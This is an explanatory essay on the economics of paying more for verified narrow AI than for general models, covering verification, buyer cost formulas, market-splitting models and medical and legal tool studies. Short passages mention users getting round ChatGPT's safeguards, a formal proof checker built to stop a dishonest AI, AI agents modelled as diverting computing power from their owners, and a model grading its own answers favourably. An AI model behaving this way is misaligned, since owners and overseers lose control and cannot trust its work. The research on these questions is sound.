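# Will Buyers Pay More for Verified Narrow AI Than for Cheaper General Models?

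## The two kinds of product and the question between them

A company that wants software to read medical scans, check invoices or draft letters can buy two kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). A verified narrow system does one defined job and comes with a proof or independent test results covering that job. A general model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, will attempt almost any task a user can describe, but nobody supplies a proof or certificate for the buyer's particular job. The general model is often cheaper because its developer spreads the cost of one system over very many customers. A buyer who chooses the narrow system for its evidence pays an assurance premium, which is the extra price over that of the next-best product without such evidence. There are two open questions in AI governance, the study of how laws, markets and institutions steer the technology: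 whether enough buyers will pay this premium, and whether a seller can keep charging it.

### Testing, verification, certification and assurance

A microwave oven shows what these words mean. Its maker has to make sure that the oven never heats while the door is open.

Testing means running the product and watching what happens. An engineer opens the door ten thousand times in mid-cycle and counts how often the heating carries on. The result covers the cases tried and, by statistical inference, other cases like them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles would still complete a million without any about 37% of the time, so ruling out that rate with 95%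 confidence takes roughly three million miles without a failure. The inference also stops holding if conditions change, for instance if other drivers learn to bully the car. Test results are also weak evidence of how a product will withstand deliberate attack. According to the paper, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

Verification means showing by reasoning that the product meets a written specification in every case the specification covers. The engineer traces the oven's wiring and finds that the heating current has to pass through the door switch, so no sequence of button presses can start it with the door open. For software, the strictest form is formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating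 system). Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British state-funded research programme, that seL4 and other verified components held up under sustained attack by hired testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But a proof covers only the design. If the door switch's contacts fuse shut, the oven can heat with the door open even though the proof is still correct.

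In certification, an outside assessor examines a product or a firm and states that it met a named standard. That statement is the certificate, and on the oven it is a laboratory's mark on the back plate. A certificate's value depends on what the standard requires and how thoroughly the assessor checked.

Assurance is evidence, checkable by someone other than the seller, that a system stays within stated limits on failure. For the oven, the published standard and the laboratory's report let a shopper rely on the door switch without trusting the manufacturer's word. The physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, he says a guarantee needs a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers assemble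 such reasons into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that this practice relies on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that generative AI has none of these.

### Narrow and general

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, distinguish the two kinds of system by how developers build them. For a narrow system, developers start from a task, collect examples with correct answers, and train the system to give the same kind of answer for new inputs. For a general one, they train on a huge amount of raw data, typically by having the system fill in missing words, without a particular task in mind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses a looser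 test and counts a system as general if it can perform a wide range of tasks or if people can adapt it to do so.

The difference determines what evidence a buyer can get. To test a system that predicts which loans will go bad, an evaluator holds back several thousand past loans, runs the system on them and compares its predictions with what happened. The evaluation has an obvious target, it covers the inputs the system will receive in use, and a second evaluator with the same data will get the same result. Wang and colleagues argue that evaluations of general models have none of these properties. Evaluators instead use broad measures of reasoning or language skill, and good scores on those don't reliably predict how well a model will do a particular job.

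That claim is too strong for a buyer whose own job is well defined. A lender can run a general model on the same held-back loans. But it has no evidence from anyone else, so it must design and pay for the test alone, and repeat it whenever the developer changes the model.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a study of policing, argues that whoever builds a narrow tool has to define the task, inspect the data and measure the errors to make it work, so building the tool provides a good part of the assurance. With a general model, a police force can start on a new use just by writing a prompt, so assurance becomes an optional extra that somebody has to decide to buy.

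Narrowness does not guarantee good performance. Relins and Birks concede that narrow systems in criminal justice, including face recognition and reoffending scores, have a poor record. Narrowness makes the error rate measurable, but only under certain conditions. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) ties the predictable performance of narrow systems to inputs that resemble their training data.

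### Four products that are easy to confuse

Sales language blurs the line between narrow and general, and buyers in practice meet four products.

Verified narrow systems are the rarer kind. IDx-DR, for example, examines photographs of the retina only for diabetic eye disease. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018 after reviewing a clinical trial of that task. A clinic that buys it therefore has evidence of how well it detects diabetic eye disease, though the trial didn't test it on other conditions such as glaucoma.

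A specialised product is marketed for one field, is often built on a general model, and may come with no assurance. In 2024 Axon, which sells body cameras to police forces, launched Draft One, which uses an OpenAI model to turn the audio from a recording into a draft police report. The police branding doesn't show how often the drafts are wrong. Relins and Birks warn that tools like this look narrow because of their tailored packaging but still behave like the general model they are built on. Wang and colleagues still classify a general model as general after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples from one field.

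A buyer can also use a general model alone, as when an office worker pastes a contract into ChatGPT and asks for a summary. This option has the widest range of uses, but the buyer does all the checking.

The last product combines a general model with a verified checker, a small program that accepts an output only if it meets a formal specification. In 2020 OpenAI used a language model, GPT-f, to write proofs in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) report in *Provably safe systems* that it proved 56.5% of the theorems. The failed attempts did no harm because the checker rejected them. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker is a few hundred lines of human-written code, short enough for a person to read. The buyer can therefore trust an accepted output without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. This works only where someone can formally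 define a correct answer, which is possible for a proof or a piece of code but not, so far, for a summary of a witness statement. Where it works, it threatens the premium on narrow systems, because the buyer gets a general model along with evidence that its output meets the specification.

### Who wants narrow, testable systems, and what they promise

Aguirre has made the economic case most directly. On 2 February 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence*, 2026) that the main barrier to wider use of AI is that people do not trust it, because companies build one system to do everything. He argued that building tools for particular purposes, such as detecting cancer or keeping a calendar, and testing that they do those things reliably would bring "a huge economic boost" compared with the present course. He wanted an independent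 body to test each product before sale, as regulators do with medicines. In *Engineering the future* he adds that an industry confined to such tools, which he calls Tool AI, would still be enormous.

These claims are about the whole economy, and they could be true even if no buyer pays extra. This could happen if most of the gain goes to people other than the buyer, or if buyers cannot tell a tested tool from an untested one.

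A second group of proposals would require mathematical guarantees rather than testing alone. Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI to produce programs together with proofs that they are safe. People would keep control of the specification, AI would write the code and find the proof, and cheap, reliable hardware would check the proof before running the program. A dishonest AI could not cheat this check, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. The weak point is the specification, because a program can provably meet it and still be unsafe if the specification omits a safety requirement.

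Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, expanded this into a programme they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification, given the world model. For a driverless car, the world model would cover roads, weather and other drivers, and the specification would be a ranked set of rules. The car would also monitor whether the model's assumptions still held, and switch to a simpler backup controller if they did not.

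Dalrymple and colleagues argue that thorough testing is expensive and that developers must pay for it again with every new system, which tempts them to cut corners. They expect each new system to be much cheaper to verify once specifications and proof tools exist, because these can be reused. They made this forecast in 2024 and gave no prices.

The British programme that Ammann directs grew out of the same ideas. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could deliver economic value under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. By May 2026 the programme had moved £18 million from training AI models to building proof tools, because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. It had also stopped counting on timely international agreement about gatekeepers. Its first applications are in cybersecurity,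 where it mostly needs to verify ordinary software. Ammann still expects benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year in areas such as balancing electricity grids and designing clinical trials, but these are estimates of social and economic value in mature use, and customers have not yet offered to pay such sums.

### The competition

In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the strongest general models available to the public. They work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Ammann cites a test from the spring in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since overtaken by newer ones, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

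The opposing expectation is therefore that buyers will choose the more capable and cheaper product and accept the uncertainty. Michael Barrett, a Conservative member of the Canadian committee, put a version of this argument to Aguirre, observing that demand had produced the AI products now on the market. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, deplores the building of AI agents but likewise says that laboratories build them because users want them.

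### Why the answer matters

If buyers do pay for assurance, markets supply some safety on their own, because a developer who invests in proof or independent testing earns the money back and competitors have a reason to follow. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that commercial pressure can contribute a good deal to safety. They point out that large firms already treat uncertainty about AI as a business risk and hold back because of it, and that some AI suppliers have promised customers unlimited compensation for certain losses to keep up sales. These promises show that customers care about the risk, but they also suggest that a seller can sometimes satisfy customers by promising to pay, without providing any evidence about failure.

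If buyers do not pay for assurance, its supply depends on someone who can require it, such as a legislature that bans sales without approval, an insurer that refuses cover, or a purchaser as large as a health service. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect the public. The AI research newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a paper on the economics of very capable AI that calls for verification to grow in step with what AI can do, with liability rules as one of the means.

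Aguirre seems to doubt that buyers will do it unprompted. Later in the same hearing, in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, he described a chicken-and-egg problem. He said it is hard to build up organisations to evaluate and certify AI models because there is "no customer" for them without regulation that requires such checks. Legislators, meanwhile, find it daunting to write rules for so many different uses. As a small first step, he proposed requiring the maker of an AI tool to state what the tool is for, so that someone can begin to assess whether it is fit for that purpose.

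## The buyer's calculation

Suppose a customs broker uses AI to fill in import declarations for its clients. It can use a verified narrow system or a general model, and it wants to know how much more the narrow system is worth. With either product, the broker gains the value of the finished work. It pays the price, the cost of checking the output and its part of the losses from errors that slip past the checks. One task is therefore worth

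v − p − c − s·D·f

to the broker, where

- v is the value of the work;
- p is the price per task;
- c is the checking cost, which is what the broker spends per task on reviewing the output;
- D is the loss per failure, whoever suffers it;
- f is the residual failure rate, which is the chance per task of a harmful failure that remains after the broker's own checks;
- s is the buyer's share of the loss, which is the fraction of D that the broker ends up paying.

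Write N for the narrow system and G for the general model. A rational broker chooses the narrow system if a task is worth at least as much with it as with the general model. Putting the two prices on one side gives

pN − pG ≤ s·D·(fG − fN) + (cG − cN) − (vG − vN)

The left side is the assurance premium, and the right side is the most the broker should pay. The term s·D·(fG − fN) is the expected loss the broker avoids because the narrow system fails less often. The term (cG − cN) is what the broker saves on checking, since staff can review well-evidenced output more lightly. The term (vG − vN) is the value of the extra work that only the general model does, so it counts against the narrow system.

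### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a seriously wrong declaration costs $20,000 in fines and delays. After checking, one in every 10,000 of the general model's declarations is still seriously wrong, compared with one in every 100,000 of the narrow system's. Checking the narrow system's work also costs 50 cents less per declaration. But the general model also answers clients' questions and chases missing invoices, which is worth an extra $1.00 per declaration.

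If the broker bears the whole loss, the lower failure rate saves it $20,000 × 0.00009, or $1.80 per declaration. Adding the 50 cents and subtracting the dollar leaves a premium of at most $1.30. If the broker bears only a quarter of the loss, because the law or its contracts leave the rest with the client, the saving falls to 45 cents and the maximum premium to minus 5 cents, so the broker takes the general model even if the two products cost the same. With these figures, the broker must bear about 28% of the loss before it will pay any premium.

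| Case | Loss avoided | Checking saved | Value lost | Largest premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker bears the whole loss | $1.80 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.30 |
| Broker bears a quarter of the loss | $0.45 | $0.50 | $1.00 | −$0.05 |
| Whole loss, general model fails half as often | $0.80 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $0.30 |
| Whole loss, narrow system never fails | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Whole loss, a failure costs $200,000 | $18.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $17.50 |

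The premium depends far more on the general model's failure rate than on the narrow system's. Halving the general model's failure rate cuts the premium from $1.30 to 30 cents, while eliminating the narrow system's remaining failures raises it by only 20 cents. The premium reaches zero when the general model fails about once in 29,000 declarations, even though the narrow system would still be more than three times as reliable. A seller of assurance therefore depends heavily on the competing product's failure rate, which it does not control.

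The size of the loss and the buyer's share of it matter as much as the difference in failure rates, because the three are multiplied together. When a failure costs $200,000, a dollar of lost value hardly affects the decision. When a failure costs less than about $5,600, the broker should choose the general model even if the broker bears the whole loss. When mistakes cost little, the purchase depends on checking time and usefulness.

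The verified narrow system competes with the buyer's own checking as well as with other products, because the broker can also use the general model and check its work more carefully. Suppose a second review costs 60 cents per declaration and catches nine in ten of the remaining errors. A broker that bears the whole loss gains $1.80 from this review. The review makes the general model as reliable as the narrow system, so the most the broker should pay for the narrow system falls to 10 cents.

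A broker that bears a quarter of the loss would skip the 60-cent review because it would gain only 45 cents from it. If the broker bore none of the loss, it would have little reason to check for such errors, and the narrow system's saving on checking would disappear too. The narrow system would then have to cost a dollar less than the general model for the broker to choose it.

Per-task figures look small, but a broker that files 100,000 declarations a year and bears the whole loss could pay up to $130,000 more a year. Whether that is enough for the seller depends largely on how many customers and tasks the cost of certification is spread across.

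### Why the market is likely to split

Buyers of the same software differ in how much a failure would cost them. In the formula this cost is s·D, the buyer's exposure. A buyer chooses the narrow system if

s·D ≥ (premium + (vG − vN) − (cG − cN)) / (fG − fN)

With the example's figures and a premium of $1.30, buyers choose the narrow system if their exposure is above $20,000 and the general model if it is below.

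Mussa and Rosen's *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978) sets out a standard model of this kind of market. All buyers prefer higher quality, but they differ in how much extra they would pay for one more unit of it. The seller cannot tell the buyers apart, so it offers them all the same list of qualities and prices, and those who care most about quality choose the best versions. For AI products, a buyer's exposure can represent how much they care about quality, and a lower failure rate can represent higher quality.

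If general models become more reliable, the assured part can lose most of its revenue and still keep a fair share of buyers. If buyers' exposures are spread evenly from zero to $40,000, half of them choose the narrow system at a premium of $1.30, and three-quarters do at 40 cents. A narrow seller with no costs per task earns most by charging a premium of about $1.55 and serving 43% of buyers, assuming the general model's price stays fixed. If the general model's failure rate then halves, the seller's best premium drops to 55 cents and its share to 34%, and its revenue falls by more than 70%.

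Assuming that stakes are spread evenly across buyers simplifies the arithmetic but is probably unrealistic. If most buyers have little at stake and a few have a great deal, the seller may do better by charging a high price to a few customers. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models competing sellers that choose which AI model to use, how much effort to put into verification and what to charge. In its model, the reliability that sellers deliver depends on how many customers have critical uses.

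Sellers also have a reason to offer products of different quality. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, model firms that first decide whether to enter a market, then choose a quality, then set a price. Two firms that choose the same quality undercut each other until the price falls to cost and neither makes a profit. Both profit if their qualities differ, because each can raise its price a little without losing all its customers. Within limits, both earn more when the better product improves, since they then compete less directly.

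Their result also limits how many sellers can charge a premium. When the richest buyer has between two and four times the income of the poorest, only two products can hold a share of the market. If three or more firms enter, none of them earns any revenue. The exact numbers depend on their assumptions, but more generally, two sellers with equally good evidence for the same job can compete the premium away.

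In both models, every buyer would choose the better product if prices were equal. AI products are different because a verified narrow system is better at avoiding failures but worse at everything outside its job. A broker who bears a quarter of the loss would therefore turn it down even at an equal price. This makes assured products unlikely to take the whole market, though a general model can do so if it becomes reliable enough.

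One company might also sell both versions. Mussa and Rosen show that a monopolist lowers the quality it offers to less demanding customers so that it can charge demanding ones more without losing them to the cheap version. In their two-customer example, slightly lowering the cheap version's quality costs the seller almost nothing and lets it charge more for the better version. An AI company could do the same with test results. Once it has tested a model for one job, it could give the results to every customer at almost no cost, but it would earn more by giving them only to customers on an expensive contract.

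### Whether firms will verify at all

A broker with little exposure turns down both the assured product and the extra review. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy around this choice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Using AI for a task involves two costs, one for doing the work and one for verifying it. The cost of having AI do the work falls as computing power and data grow. The cost of having a person verify it is the expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to discover a mistake and divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns of some coding errors within milliseconds, but an investor may need years to learn that an investment was bad. Firms use AI wherever it is cheaper than a worker, and verify the result only where they can afford to.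 As AI gets cheaper and verification does not, firms leave more of the work unchecked.

How large the budget is depends on what failures cost the firm itself. In the model, a firm chooses its verification budget B to make the following sum as small as possible:

C(B) + ℓ·(1 − τ)·(1 − m(B))·L

Here C(B) is spending on verification, L is the amount of AI work, m(B) is the fraction of that work the firm verifies, and τ measures how closely the AI's behaviour matches what people intended. Catalini and colleagues call the remaining term, ℓ, priced liability, the degree to which the firm itself bears the cost of unverified risk. It includes lost reputation and insurance costs as well as lawsuits, and plays much the same role as the buyer's share of the loss. The firm raises B until another dollar of verification saves only a dollar of priced loss. As ℓ approaches zero, verification saves the firm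 almost nothing, and the budget falls to the minimum. The budget also falls as the AI's behaviour gets closer to what people intended, for the same reason that a more reliable general model reduces the premium.

This conclusion comes from a simplified problem that includes the cost of verification and the liability but leaves out revenue. In the paper's full profit equation, a firm's revenue depends on how much of its output it verifies, so a firm that faces no liability still pays for verification if its customers will pay more for verified work. Elsewhere, Catalini and colleagues argue that credible evidence about how an output was produced commands a higher price. The collapse therefore also requires that customers either do not care about verification or cannot recognise it. Catalini and colleagues think that buyers often cannot recognise it, and that cheap, unaudited AI work will therefore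 crowd out more careful work.

Verification also depends less on human time for some jobs than for others. The paper allows for "easy verification", where checking an answer takes far less effort than understanding how the AI found it. For example, a small proof checker can verify a mathematical proof with hardly any expert time. The assumption that verification requires human time looks much safer for long-term business strategy, where results take years to appear.

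Firms might also have one AI check another. Catalini and colleagues argue that this gives false confidence because similar systems miss the same errors. They include the problem in their economic model as a large penalty but do not estimate its size. The concern is reasonable for two copies of one model, but it applies less to a checker that works differently. A buyer would need to measure how many of the general model's failures the checker catches.

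Even they expect firms to keep hiring expert checkers in healthcare, finance and defence, where failures are costly to the firm or regulators demand checks. They expect verification to disappear where harm is spread thinly over many people or appears late. The market again splits according to how much of the loss reaches the firm.

When one firm verifies its AI, others benefit from the tools and safety knowledge it produces. This free-riding leads each firm to do less verification than would be best for all. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that competition pushes in the opposite direction. In his model, several firms use the same provider's language model and bear the cost of its accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about cancellations. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so competing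 firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

The two results are compatible because Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the firms money, and he leaves out catastrophic risks. In his model, competition strengthens a safety incentive that liability or reputation has already created. The upstream provider may still invest too little in safety, because it has to bargain over its fee and cannot collect the full benefit. If so, general models will remain less reliable than their users would jointly pay for, which leaves more room for a premium on narrow systems.

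### Where the calculation breaks

The formula multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, which works for losses that a firm can absorb many times over. Suppose each declaration also carries a 1 in 100 million chance of a $50 million disaster, such as mislabelled cargo setting fire to a ship. The expected loss is 50 cents per declaration. But a broker worth $5 million can lose only $5 million, so its own expected loss is 5 cents, and the other 45 cents fall on the shipowner, the crew and others. The formula can't be used to predict whether the broker's owners would pay well over 5 cents to avoid ruin or accept the risk because limited liability protects the rest of their wealth.

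Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, adjusts the calculation for buyers who do care about disasters. He compares a system that makes smaller errors on average with a steadier one that makes fewer extreme errors. In his model, harm grows faster than the size of the error, so one huge mistake is worse than many small ones that add up to the same total. Buyers whose stakes exceed some threshold therefore choose the steadier system, and the rest choose the one with the better average. If harm grew only in proportion to error, every buyer would choose the better average. So a steadier narrow system could earn a premium from some customers even if the general model had the lower average error.

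The buyer's calculation still holds when third parties are harmed, but the buyer's best choice is then a bad one for everyone else. The broker that bears a quarter of the loss saves 5 cents per declaration by choosing the general model at an equal price, but this adds $1.35 of expected loss for its clients and others. The net loss is $1.30 per declaration.

The problem is harder when many firms contribute to one shared danger. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies an economy in which AI agents divert computing power from the work their owners want. The more they divert in total, the more likely a loss that hits all firms together. Each owner would suffer from that loss but is too small to change its probability, so it has almost no reason to pay to reduce the danger. Pinter finds that when all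 firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the benefit. A small, coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still leave people better off.

Buyers often do not know the failure rates. If the broker bears the whole loss but knows only that the general model fails between once in 50,000 and once in 5,000 declarations, the largest premium worth paying could be anywhere from minus 30 cents to $3.30. Showing that the narrow system's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 representative declarations without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for the driverless car.

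Published averages can also systematically understate the errors users encounter. Gans compares a general model's knowledge to a bridge with a safe 2-metre span and a dangerous 8-metre span. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the walk on the longer one, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Users likewise encounter a model's large knowledge gaps more often than its small ones, which a benchmark fails to reflect if it weights every gap equally. In the basic version of Gans's model, users' average error is twice what such a benchmark shows. If the same held for the broker's failure rates, the premium calculated from a benchmark would be 30 cents when the right figure was $1.30.

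Experience can reduce this uncertainty. Gans finds that users learn fairly quickly where a model is reliable when their work is narrow and repetitive. Customs declarations are work of this kind, so a broker might learn to route the difficult cases to staff and safely use a general model for the rest. But learning this way means letting some failures happen, which the buyers with the highest exposure can least tolerate.

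The person who chooses the product is rarely the person who bears the loss. At a broker that files 1,000 declarations a year, the general model has about a 74% chance of getting through three years without a serious failure. A manager whose bonus depends on cutting costs will probably have collected it and moved on before anything goes wrong. A manager who fears blame may instead buy a certificate that costs the firm more than it saves.

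The same problem extends to the staff who use the product. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Some workers rationally delegate too much, and a more capable AI system can improve or worsen the quality of their work. Rewarding workers for checking leads more of them to do it. Without such rewards, the general model's real failure rate may be higher than the figure a broker used to choose the product, because that figure assumed checks that the broker's staff have stopped making.

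## How narrow products compare with general models on quality and price

To use the formula, a buyer needs to know how often each product fails, how much work it does and what it costs. The best public evidence comes from medicine and law, where professionals use both general models and products made for their field. Almost all of the specialised products lack assurance, meaning that no outside assessor has certified how often their answers are wrong. Comparing them with general models shows how specialisation affects quality, but it doesn't test a verified narrow system.

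### Clinical tools

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI answer doctors' questions about diagnoses, drugs and treatments. Both rely heavily on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from passages that software finds in a library of documents. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health and his colleagues compared the two tools with three general models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

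The products answered 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is modeled on the US medical licensing exam. They wrote answers to 500 items from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores answers against criteria set by doctors. They also answered 100 real queries that doctors had put to a language model. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on the two benchmarks.

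| Product | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

Twelve clinicians judged answers to the real queries without knowing which product had produced them. They rated the general models higher than both clinical tools, which did about as well as the AI summary that Google shows above its search results.

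On the exam, Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500. The gaps on HealthBench are much wider, but a panel of three AI models graded the benchmark answers. According to Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, peer reviewers objected that general models had trained on answers to the public benchmark questions, which could also bias them as graders. Oermann's team added the real queries in response. Two outside experts told Spichak that these queries were the most compelling part of the study. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, added that ranking whole answers favours general models because they write more fluently.

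Both companies criticized the study. UpToDate complained that nobody could reproduce the sample, because the researchers had released their scoring criteria and some example questions but not the full set of questions. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*, accused the researchers of bias. It said they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and had published only after it refused. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its interests as the journal required and stood by the results.

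*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, tested the same two tools against older general models. The tools' MedQA scores are identical in both versions, to a tenth of a point, which suggests that the team reused the tools' answers from autumn 2025 and updated only the general models. Comparing old answers with newer models would have been unfair to the tools, but it can't explain the result, because GPT-5, a general model from August 2025, had already scored 96.2% on MedQA in the earlier version.

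Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that retrieval may be part of the problem, because a model can give a worse answer if the search finds the wrong document or the model uses the search results badly. They also found that OpenEvidence scored well below 100% on licensing-exam questions, although the company had advertised a perfect score.

A second study reached the opposite conclusion. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US doctors compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that other doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate.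 OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, source quality and how easily a doctor could verify the answer.

OpenEvidence ran the survey itself, although the researchers were independent and had agreed to the method. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. Half of the raters already had OpenEvidence accounts, but the tool also led among those who did not, by a smaller margin. The median rating took about two minutes, long enough to form a preference but rarely long enough to check a clinical claim against the literature. Every model did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter one.

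In both studies, the source of the real questions favoured the products that won. Oermann's team took its queries from a hospital's ChatGPT system, Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence, and doctors may well use the two products for different purposes. But the source of the questions cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because OpenEvidence trailed badly on HealthBench in the first study and led on HealthBench questions in the second. The grading probably matters too, since AI models marked the answers in the first study and doctors chose between answers in the second. When Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat the doctors' comparisons, the models usually picked the same best product as the doctors but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers.

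### Dangerous errors

A product can give better answers on average and still make dangerous mistakes more often, so these scores are a poor substitute for the failure rates in the buyer's calculation. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring those rates. It used real cases in which a general doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists and other doctors rated 4,249 possible actions by how much they could help or harm the patient, and an error counted as severe only if all three doctors rating it agreed.

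The revised version of the paper, which includes models from 2026, covers 20 general and medical models and four clinical tools. The four tools had the lowest rates of severe error. Across all the systems, the rate ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as not ordering a necessary test. The clinical tools also performed better when the researchers changed details of a case that should not have affected the advice.

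Some of the clinical tools' advantage may come from instructions that a buyer could write for a general model. Asking for a complete plan improved the general models' answers but made the clinical tools' answers worse, probably because the tools already contained carefully written instructions. As a group, the clinical tools still did better than the general models with every type of prompt.

These figures should not go straight into the formula. The range includes older and weaker models, so the 22-point spread is much larger than the gap between a clinical tool and a leading general model. The test also counts errors before a doctor reviews the advice, but the buyer needs the residual failure rate, which counts only the errors that remain after review. Wu and colleagues could run their full tests only on tools whose makers gave them automated access, so the four tools may not represent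 the rest of the market.

Two products that make the same number of errors can have very different expected losses, because sending a healthy patient to hospital wastes money, while sending someone with a heart attack home can kill them. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence tended to err towards caution. It cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for consumers, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. ChatGPT Health is also a specialised product, so specialisation alone does not guarantee safety.

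The medical evidence therefore somewhat supports the idea that specialised tools make fewer dangerous errors, even though general models score higher on exams. It doesn't yet give a clinic a number it could use to set a price. Doctors can also use both. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor and a senior author on the NOHARM paper, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. The specialised product's value to a buyer like him depends on how much it adds to a general model he already has.

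### Legal research tools

By early 2024, some sellers of legal research software were advertising "hallucination-free" citations, meaning that the AI would not make things up. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested this claim that spring in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They registered more than 200 legal questions in advance, put them to GPT-4 and to three products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source in support of a claim.

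LexisNexis's product hallucinated on about 17% of questions and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw product on about 33%. Both hallucinated less than GPT-4, as did Thomson Reuters's other product, Ask Practical Law AI, so specialisation helped. But part of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers more than 60% of the time. When the two Thomson Reuters products gave a direct answer, it was not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's.

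Many of the errors would also have taken a lot of work to find. Westlaw's product sometimes described a court's decision as the opposite of what it was, and LexisNexis's product cited a ruling as good law alongside the very case that had overturned it. A lawyer who only confirmed that the cases existed would have missed both errors. Such tools can therefore reduce the number of failures without saving the buyer much checking time.

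That study is out of date because both sides have since changed their products. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT with three legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four beat the human lawyers and scored within four points of each other. According to *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, the test used 200 questions about US law, and none of the market leaders took part. With so few questions, chance alone could easily produce a four-point gap. The result gives a law firm little reason to pay more for one of these three tools for its accuracy, but it doesn't apply to LexisNexis or Westlaw, which weren't tested.

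The rate of invented citations did not fall steadily across eight generations of ChatGPT models, according to a comparison cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that a newer general model fails less often.

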